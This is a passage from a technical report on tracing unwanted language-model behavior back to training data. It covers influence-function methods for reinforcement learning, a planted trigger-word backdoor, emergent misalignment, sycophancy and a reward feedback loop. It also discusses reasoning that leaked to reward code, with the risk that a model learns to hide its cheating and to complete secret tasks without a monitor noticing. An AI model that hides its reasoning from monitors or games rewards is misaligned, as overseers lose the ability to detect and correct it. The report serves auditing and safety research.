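where $b$ is the number of records in the batch. Each later update changes $\delta$ in two ways. Written with the same signs as above, the rule for update $j$ of a later round $t$ is

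$$\delta_t^{(j)} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\,\delta_t^{(j-1)} \;+\; \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x u(x)\,\big[\nabla \log P(x)\cdot\delta_t^{(0)}\big]$$

The first term is the optimization effect. It describes how training on the same later data would shrink, enlarge or turn the existing difference, with $H$ again measuring how gradients change with the weights (here summed over the batch). The second is the sampling effect. $P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates record $x$, and $\delta_t^{(0)}$ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model generates its rollouts. The bracket therefore estimates how much more likely the original record made each later one, and the sum adds up the pushes from those later records. In the round that produced the original record, the buffer already exists, so only the optimization effect applies. The final score is

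$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{final}})\cdot\delta_{\text{final}}$$

Episode A from the two-weight model shows how the sign of a score can change. With $\eta/b$ = 0.01, its initial difference is (0.03, −0.04), which gives a score of +0.02. If the optimization effect of the next update halves the difference in the first weight and leaves the second alone, the difference becomes (0.015, −0.04) and the score falls to −0.01. If the next batch also contains a record with a push of (4, 2) that episode A made 30% more likely, the sampling effect adds 0.01 × 0.3 × (4, 2), or (0.012, 0.006), to the difference and brings the score back to +0.02. An auditor who left out the sampling effect would conclude that episode A had weakened the behavior.

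Following $\delta$ forward separately for each record would take far too long. Liu and colleagues instead start from the final behavior and work backward through training, which scores every record in one pass. The method needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, so the software never has to build the full Hessian. On the six control tasks, scoring and retraining on the filtered data together added 62% to 128% to the time for each round. With a simpler approximation of the Hessian, training a language model took about 1.5 times as long per step.

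To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed 100 random groups of 4,096 records each from two simulated robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. They retrained 32 times without each group, let the retrained agent generate new rollouts, and averaged the results. They then measured the rank correlation between each group's total score and the actual effect of removing it. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the groups in the right order.

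| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both tasks, but by less than two standard errors in each case (if the errors are independent) and with only three random seeds. The correlations were also low, at about 0.2. The groups were large relative to the 4,096 records that one round of training in these environments normally collects. Liu and colleagues used groups because removing a single record usually changes so little that random variation between runs hides the effect.

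The scores were more accurate when the later rollouts stayed fixed. In that simpler test, RL-IF's estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining over up to five rounds, while TracIn's did so over only one. RL-IF is therefore better supported as an estimate of what happens when training is replayed on a fixed log than when the later rollouts are collected again.

Used as a filter, the optimization-only version reduced the number of rollouts needed to match standard training by an average of 42.8% across six control tasks. It also used less data than Hu and colleagues' method on all six. Looking further ahead helped up to about five rounds, after which the benefit leveled off or declined slightly.

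### Whether the sampling effect can be dropped

The two versions of RL-IF got almost identical results on Ant and HalfCheetah, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect alone is often a good approximation. An auditor who dropped the sampling effect would be going back to fixed-log replay.

The Ant and HalfCheetah tests covered two consecutive rounds, so removing a record from the first could affect only one further round of training data. There was little time for a small change in the rollouts to build on itself. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between the two versions, as a share of the largest optimization effect that the same updates could have. After $n$ later rounds, the limit is

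$$e^{\alpha} n^{\alpha} - 1$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the initial learning rate, the size of the gradients and how sensitive the rollouts are to the weights. This result assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the episode, so that after 41 rounds it is 1/41 of its initial value.

The more general theorem doesn't require a falling learning rate, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. If the sampling effect can add at most 5% in each round, the limit after $n$ rounds is $1.05^n - 1$. After one round, both limits are about 5%. After the 41 rounds between step 90 and step 132, the limit is about 27% with the falling learning rate (and $\alpha = 0.05$) but about 640% without it. These are worst cases, and the actual gap could be far smaller, but a guarantee that allows the missing part to be six times as large as the part the auditor calculated is of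 no use.

FrozenLake is a counterexample even over two rounds. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the single-record effects from their 256 retraining runs. Scores that included both effects had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for scores that included only the optimization effect and 0.54 for TracIn. The two lower correlations were imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.16. FrozenLake had a higher learning rate and a much flatter loss than the robot tasks, so later updates did less to pull the weights back. A ratio that Liu and colleagues use to indicate when sampling matters was about 18,000 times as large for FrozenLake as for Ant.

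In self-training, the sampling effect can also act through the tasks a model sets itself and the rewards it assigns itself. RL-IF's practical version of the formula would miss some of this, because it replaces the probability of the whole record with the probability of the action given the situation. If the situation is a puzzle that the model wrote, the calculation leaves out the change in how likely the model was to write that puzzle. An auditor could add the proposer's tokens to the calculation, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their language-model experiment used human-written prompts and windows of two rounds, and it measured toxicity and training speed, not the size of the sampling effect.

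The claim therefore does not extend to a long self-training run, and Liu and colleagues say that when sampling becomes dominant is an open question. It is sensible to calculate both versions over a short window and treat an episode as unresolved if they disagree. Over longer periods, the scores are mainly useful for choosing which episodes to remove together in a rerun.

### Records that each method needs

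None of these methods can run on the minimum record alone, because calculating a gradient requires the weights themselves. All of them also need each episode's tokens, loss mask and advantage, and the generation probabilities used in the clipped loss. RL-IF needs the weights from before every update in its window, but an auditor who can repeat updates accurately could recompute most of those weights from a few saved checkpoints. The table lists what each method would need in a self-training loop besides these episode records.

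| Method | Period covered | Saved weights | Other training records | Data for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Any updates with saved weights | Before each update scored | Learning rate, and which updates used each episode | Prompt and text that show the behavior |
| Hu and colleagues | One round | Start of the round; every update for the full version | Complete buffer | An action and its situation, or the buffer's advantages |
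| Shu and colleagues | One round | Start of the round | Complete buffer, with value estimates | Set of preferred answers, or examples of the behavior |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | Several rounds | Before every update in the window | Every batch in order, with learning rates | Rollouts and advantages from the final model, or text that shows the behavior |
| RL-IF, both effects | Several rounds | Before every update in the window | The same, plus prompts and tokens for every proposal, attempt and verdict that shaped later data | Rollouts and advantages from the final model, or text that shows the behavior |

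## How well attribution finds the data behind unwanted behavior

An attribution method can give every episode a precise score and still rank the wrong episodes highest. The most direct check is to remove the highest-scoring data, retrain the model and measure whether the behavior becomes rarer. A fair test compares the result with a model retrained after removing the same amount of data at random, because any retraining changes a model somewhat. Attribution methods have done fairly well in such tests on fixed datasets and much less well in reinforcement learning.

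### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

AllenAI published the training data and intermediate checkpoints for its language model OLMo 2. Late in training, AllenAI used 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, to make the model favor responses like the accepted ones. Twenty other models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that after preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with harmful requests 7.63% of the time when they ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It still refused harmful requests on their own. Before preference training, it almost never complied in either case.

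To find the pairs responsible, they compared activations instead of gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally at each layer as it processes text, and their average over a response, $\bar a$, gives a rough summary of what the response is like. Xiao and Aranguri calculated one difference for each training pair and another for the behavior:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(r^+) - \bar a(r^-), \qquad v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(r_1) - \bar a(r_0)$$

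Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the accepted and rejected responses, $r_1$ is a harmful response from the finished model, and $r_0$ is the earlier checkpoint's refusal. The activations all come from that earlier checkpoint as it reads each response after its prompt. A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the behavior's difference were (2, 2), a pair with a difference of (3, 0) would score 0.71 and a pair with a difference of (0, −1) would score −0.71.

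Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behavior's difference over 150 prompts. When they added the resulting direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations, its harmful compliance on requests with formatting instructions rose from 0% to 29%, so the direction captured the habit. They then retrained after either removing the top-ranked pairs or swapping the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. Training on the original data gave 7.63%.

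| Change to the data | Activation score | Gradient score | Toxicity rating by a language model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 5.13 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 6.78 |
| Remove 12,000 pairs | 3.30 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 8.18 |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 6.67 |
| Switch 3,000 pairs | 6.38 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 7.68 |
| Switch 12,000 pairs | 6.33 | 2.57 | 4.63 | 5.16 |
| Switch 30,000 pairs | 1.66 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 4.96 |

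Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63% without lowering the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. In many top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Switching the labels on 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78%, but the mathematics score fell from 72.5% to 68.2%.

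Only part of that 78% is due to attribution. Switching 30,000 pairs at random cut the rate by 35%, probably because wrong labels weaken everything the model learns from the pairs, including the habit. When pairs were removed instead, activation scores were the best guide only at the largest number of removals. At 3,000 removals, gradient scores and a language model's toxicity ratings of the responses both worked better. Small gaps in the table may be due to chance, since the reported error ranges cover differences between test prompts but not between training runs. The rates after the three random removals alone ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%.

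Activation scores had a clearer advantage in cost. Ranking the whole dataset with them cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

Removing whole sources reduced the harmful rate the most, by 85% to 1.17%. Xiao and Aranguri used a variant of the activation score to find the four source models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair that contained a response from any of the four. Those models had written about a quarter of all the accepted responses, so this was a far larger change to the data, and no run removed four models at random for comparison. The result still suggests a useful approach for self-training, where an auditor could group episodes by the proposer's checkpoint or the prompt template and test each group. This requires a provenance record for every episode.

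Scores of this kind can help an auditor who does not yet know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri compared random user prompts with random training pairs, grouped similar ones together, and read through the clusters. One cluster contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Others reflected harmless changes, such as more bold text and longer replies to greetings. People still had to decide which clusters mattered.

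### Using a concept as the target

The choice of target can lead an auditor to the wrong data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy rules. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Similarly, an auditor who scored episodes against the exact wording of the "uh-oh" passage might find episodes about convoluted Python functions instead of ones about outsmarting people.

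Kowal and colleagues use a concept as the target instead. They represent the concept, such as "evil", as a direction $v$ in the model's activations, and measure how far the activations $a(x)$ for a test text $x$ point that way:

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

They then apply the influence-function calculation to $f_v$. For the revenge answer, this version linked the behavior to training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They also show that two much faster scores are rough approximations of it:

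$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big[a(y) - a(y')\big], \qquad \text{vector filter} = v \cdot a(y)$$

Here $y$ is the response in the training data, and $y'$ is what the model would have answered before training on it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their four datasets covered extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were ordinary. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

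Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. In the main tests, which measured how "evil" a Qwen model became, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, this raised the evil score from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

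The fast methods did well when the bad data resembled the bad behavior, as with extreme opinions, but the vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics data. The fast methods are weakest when the data looks nothing like the behavior it causes. This is a serious limitation because attribution is most valuable in those cases. When the data does resemble the behavior, an auditor can find it by reading or searching the logs.

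The projection difference also must be adapted for self-generated data. It measures how a training response differs from what the model would have written, but in a self-training loop the model did write the response, so the differences for any one prompt average out to zero. An auditor could either multiply each difference by the rollout's advantage, which determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, or compare high- and low-scoring attempts in the same group, much as Xiao and Aranguri compare accepted and rejected responses. Neither study tests these changes.

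### When bad data is not the cause

Some studies measure only whether a method finds bad examples that the researchers planted. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. In a second test, they planted 250 examples that taught the model to insult users whose prompts began with "TY". In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a false claim, such as that the symbol for silver is Na.

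Representation gradient tracing builds a signature for each example from two parts. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the request. The second is a gradient at the first token of the response, taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights. This gradient describes how the activations would have to change to make that response more likely. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and the signature of the bad output.

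In the first two tests, at least 96.6% of the method's 250 top-ranked examples were planted. On the harmful examples, the best of six older methods reached 24% to 29%. For the false facts, 88% to 98% of the method's 100 top-ranked examples were planted.

These tests were easy in one respect, because a text search for "TY" would have found every example in the second test. Li and colleagues did not retrain the models without the flagged examples, so the results show that the method finds planted data but do not measure how much each example contributed. They say that behaviors arising from many subtle examples need further study. A signature built on the first token of a response might also miss much of a long rollout, where the important passage may come thousands of tokens later.

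Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show why finding bad examples is not enough. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then scored the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained. They repeated each condition 12 times with different starting weights and data orders, so their results are more reliable than those from single runs.

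| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Barely changed |
| Highest influence scores | About 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All 5,900 examples contained bad advice, so a perfect detector of bad advice would have flagged every one. Yet some examples contributed far more to the unwanted behavior than others, and how harmful an example looked predicted its contribution poorly. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad and good advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than influence functions did. But it was no better than influence functions at choosing which examples to remove.

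The effects were modest, however. Removing the most influential fifth of examples left the misalignment rate at about 40%, and even models trained only on low-scoring examples became misaligned. Paulo and colleagues could not convincingly explain why some examples were more influential. Their scores and those of Kowal and colleagues are evidence that gradients carry information about causes, but two researchers worked on both studies, so the evidence is not fully independent.

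The most influential examples also differed between models. For two of the three kinds of bad advice, scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. An auditor should therefore calculate scores with the audited model's own checkpoints rather than with a smaller or more convenient model.

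Data can closely match a behavior without being able to cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the pretraining data behind emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, and compared four models after fine-tuning on bad advice and on good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "evil" persona.

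They then turned individual features up or down. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, strengthening one persona feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. This showed that the features caused the behavior, but not which training data had produced them.

Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated the features. They used a public collection because the models' pretraining data is secret. The top documents often featured villains, domination and harmful plans. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text seems to matter. Data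 from a self-training loop has both, so it may have more influence than human writing on the same subject.

### A trigger planted during reinforcement learning

In all these studies, removing or adding some of the data could change the behavior, but that isn't true of every behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), cited in Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), found that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, was spread across an entire preference dataset. Activation-based attribution could not filter it out without removing much of the data. If thousands of episodes each strengthened a goal slightly, an auditor would face the same problem, and no single episode would explain the goal.

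Testing an attribution method requires a cause for it to find, so Nautiyal planted one in a test system called BehaviorTrace. The system teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model first goes through 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples of the link. It then trains for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others at the same prompt, here in groups of four. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts can receive a bonus of 8 for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

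Nautiyal trained the model three times with different random seeds. On 20 test prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for "QZXBT", the final models produced it 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

Retraining confirmed the cause in a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference on any seed.

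Three details qualify that confirmation. On the first seed, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time after the removal, so the initial fine-tuning explained much of the behavior. The runs also came before Nautiyal added checks for faulty runs, which later caught one that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint. The paper does not specify whether the retrained models learned from the logged rollouts or generated new ones, so the drops could come from either procedure.

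### Gradient size, fluency and chance

The first test of attribution used one saved gradient per training step. Nautiyal ranked the steps by how well their gradients matched the target, using a cosine version of TracIn and two other methods. A control ranked the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behavior. The table shows what share of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus when the number selected equals the number of boosted rollouts.

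| Steps ranked | Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Cosine match with target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| All | Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| All | Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Early steps that changed the weights | Cosine match with target | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Early steps that changed the weights | Gradient size only | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
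| Early steps that changed the weights | Random | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.443 |

Across all steps, the cosine method did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size did about as well. A group adds to a GRPO update only if its rewards differ, and the bonus created more such groups, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients. Both rankings found the steps in which the model learned something, but did not identify what it learned. *Absolute Zero* compares attempts across many puzzles instead of one, so its groups should rarely have identical rewards, and this problem may be weaker there.

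Among the early steps that changed the weights, no method did noticeably better than chance. This is partly because each step's 16 rollouts shared one saved gradient, so no method could distinguish between them. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only 0.55 to 0.58. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that score each rollout separately.

A baseline modeled on Hu and colleagues' method scored zero across all steps, because it considered only recent rollouts and all the boosted ones came early.

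Nautiyal needed a gradient for each rollout to test rollouts individually, but the training logs contained only hashes of the text. Nautiyal could not recompute the original rollouts' gradients, and so generated new rollouts from the checkpoint at step 100. The test therefore measured whether a method could separate new rollouts that contained "QZXBT" from those that did not, which is easier to arrange than testing whether it could find the rollouts that taught the model the word. Logs with the full text would have allowed this harder and more useful test.

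By step 100, 82% to 93% of the new rollouts contained the word. That created another false signal, because a response without it was now unusual for the model. Nautiyal ranked rollouts by fluency, the average log probability the model gave to its own tokens. This ranking took no account of the behavior, yet on all three seeds it separated the two kinds of rollout at least as well as any gradient method in the same sample.

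Nautiyal then corrected for fluency and tested two scores. The first compared the direction of each rollout's gradient with a target made from pairs of sentences that differed only in the trigger word. The second was the gradient's size. The table gives the probability that each score ranks a rollout with the trigger word above one without it from the same group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

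| Seed | Direction of gradient | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

In seed 1, direction appeared to work and size did not, but in seed 0 the results were reversed. When Nautiyal generated a second set of rollouts from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and its confidence interval now included 0.5. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they account only for variation within one set of rollouts.

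One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone with a target built from places where the model had actually used the word, and the cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, all clearly above zero. With an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. In a whole response, the gradients of the other tokens probably outweigh those of these few.

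This makes scoring individual tokens or short passages promising, but it has not yet solved the auditor's problem, because a text search can find a made-up word without gradients. Nautiyal acknowledges that string matching and the advantages nearly identify the boosted rollouts by themselves. It is still unknown whether token scores can trace a behavior such as sycophancy, which has no characteristic word.

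### Checks before trusting a score

BehaviorTrace, by one independent researcher, used one small model, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one artificial behavior first introduced by supervised fine-tuning. The cosine score was the only attribution method it tested on single rollouts with fluency controlled, and the comparison left out RL-IF, which follows an episode's effect through later updates. The results show that convincing attribution scores can come from something other than the behavior, and there is no obvious reason a larger model or a self-training loop would prevent this. The study is too narrow to establish that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally.

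Nautiyal turned these problems into six checks. An audit that relies on gradient scores should meet all of them:

- Rank the same data by gradient size alone. The targeted scores should do clearly better.
- Before setting a pass mark, calculate the best possible result and the result expected by chance. If they are close together, the test cannot show much.
- Confirm that the saved gradients cover the parts of the model involved in the behavior. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 values, which covered about 43 tokens of the vocabulary and missed the trigger entirely.
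- Build the target from places where the behavior really occurred, because an invented example can point the wrong way.
- Compare the scores with a fluency ranking, and correct for fluency before interpreting them.
- Repeat the test with several training seeds and several fresh sets of rollouts.

The last check is the hardest to meet for a large model because few auditors could repeat the whole training run even once. They can still generate several sets of rollouts from a saved checkpoint and first try the method on a smaller copy of the loop with a planted behavior. If the method fails to find the planted cause, they should not use it to search for unknown ones.

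A method that passes all six checks still only produces a ranking. To confirm the cause, the auditor has to remove the top-ranked episodes and retrain, with random removals for comparison and enough repeats to rule out chance. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs per condition to measure changes of 5 to 10 percentage points.

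## Behaviors traced by comparing training records

Developers have traced unwanted behavior in large commercial models without gradients, by searching stored rollouts for the behavior and checking whether training had rewarded it. None of the published accounts describes a model that set its own tasks, but the models did learn from their own rollouts, so much of the approach carries over to self-training.

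### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

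That rise led OpenAI to check which personality settings users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of the responses. A habit picked up from the internet would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities. The instruction in the Nerdy prompt to use playful language partly explained the habit, but the word seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

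OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward signal had scored reinforcement learning rollouts whose outputs contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts from the same task whose outputs contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the word "goblin" also appeared in responses without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the word during training and found that its use rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might also triple from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to other conversations.

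Reused rollouts may have spread the verbal tic further. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It describes a feedback loop in which the model produces a rewarded tic more often, developers reuse some of those rollouts as training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the tic again. OpenAI also found the tic with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

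| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Measure the word's use across models | Text of ChatGPT responses, with dates and model versions |
| Find where the word is concentrated | Personality setting for each response |
| Compare outputs from the same task | Full text of rollouts, task and dataset identifiers, a separate score from each reward |
| Check for spread beyond the Nerdy prompt | Training step and full prompt for each rollout |
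| Look for reuse in later training | Text of the fine-tuning data, with links to the original rollouts |

OpenAI doesn't mention having the links in the table's last row, so it may not have been able to tell which examples came from rollouts that the Nerdy reward scored highly. All the training records in the table belong in the minimum record, so the investigation would have been possible without saved weights or token probabilities.

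### Why the outputs must come from the same task

Comparing outputs from different tasks can make a harmless word look rewarded. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a fantasy story, which all score 0.8, and eight attempts at a tax question, which all score 0.4. If six of the stories and one of the tax answers mention goblins, the outputs that mention them average 0.74 and the others average 0.49, even though the word made no difference to the score on either task.

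A matched comparison removes this problem by subtracting within each task first. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but one way to write the calculation for a reward component $k$ is

$$U_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\bar r_k^{\,\text{with}}(i) - \bar r_k^{\,\text{without}}(i)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks that have both kinds of output, and the two averages are the mean scores on task $i$ for outputs with and without the behavior. In the example, $U_k$ is 0. The comparison excludes tasks on which every output shows the behavior or none does, so it works best while a habit is still forming.

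In a self-training loop, an auditor can compare a solver's attempts at the same task in this way. Proposals are harder to match because their prompts rarely repeat. The auditor could load the checkpoint that wrote the suspicious proposal, generate many more proposals from the same stored prompt, and have the solver attempt them to give each one a reward. For the "uh-oh" passage, this would show whether proposals with similar boasts tended to get higher rewards than proposals without them. This test would require saved weights as well as the minimum record.

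### What the goblin account leaves unproved

OpenAI does not report how many datasets it compared, how large the differences in reward were, or how the other rewards scored. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If the word had no connection with the reward, 16 or more of the 21 would favor the creatures about 1.3% of the time. But if OpenAI had checked 20 unrelated rewards, the chance of at least one such result would be almost one in four. There was already good reason to suspect the Nerdy reward before the comparison, which makes coincidence much less likely.

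The comparison also can't show why the creature outputs scored higher. The reward may have favored playful writing in general, with goblins appearing in the more playful answers. An auditor could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" with an ordinary one and rescoring the answer with the same version of the judge. Another reward component could also have canceled the Nerdy bonus, and OpenAI doesn't report whether creature outputs had higher advantages.

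The evidence for transfer is weaker than the evidence about the reward. Transfer would make the word's frequency grow by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, but so would another reward that slightly favored the word everywhere. Running the matched comparison on rollouts without the Nerdy prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

The most important gap is that OpenAI reports no retraining without the Nerdy reward, and later events don't fill it. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less in March 2026 because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality, so the drop is little evidence of what training had done to the weights. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality and used creature words even more than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI has since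 removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models mention fewer goblins, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

OpenAI's explanation is still probably broadly right, because the concentration in one personality and the matched rewards both suggest the same source. To confirm it, OpenAI could train several copies of a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training, some with that reward and some without it.

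### Reasoning that the reward code could see

Comparing records can also reveal a training mistake before anyone has linked it to a behavior. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generally tries to keep this text from the software that assigns rewards. If a grader sees the reasoning and penalizes an admission of cheating, for instance, the model may learn to leave out the admission and still cheat.

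Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discloses that a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes came from office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

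Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had disclosed a much smaller exposure. It affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In these episodes, a simulated user asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. The card did not disclose the larger error.

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded on about 3.8% of transcripts with long chains of thought, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic interprets this as a modest improvement in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable generally, and its immediate predecessor had been trained with the same error, so comparing the two cannot isolate the error's effect.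 A better test would compare how the model's reasoning changed during training in affected environments and in similar unaffected ones.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes could make safety tests of more powerful models misleading. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, points to an earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4, apparently caused by unclear priorities. It estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work. These estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood calls its account of events inside Anthropic speculation. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on chains of thought. One of the post's authors doubts these accidents are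 the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

Readers of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the same Alignment Forum post, disagreed in the comments about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that the reasoning would have been irrelevant to the reward, because the affected tasks only needed a check that the model had finished the job. Another replied that a model acting as judge might well penalize a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports the second reader. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score responses by quality, and Anthropic acknowledges that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

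Anthropic does not appear to have answered the post directly, but it returned to the problem in a later risk report. According to a Benzinga article republished by Webull in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

### The record that would have shown the error

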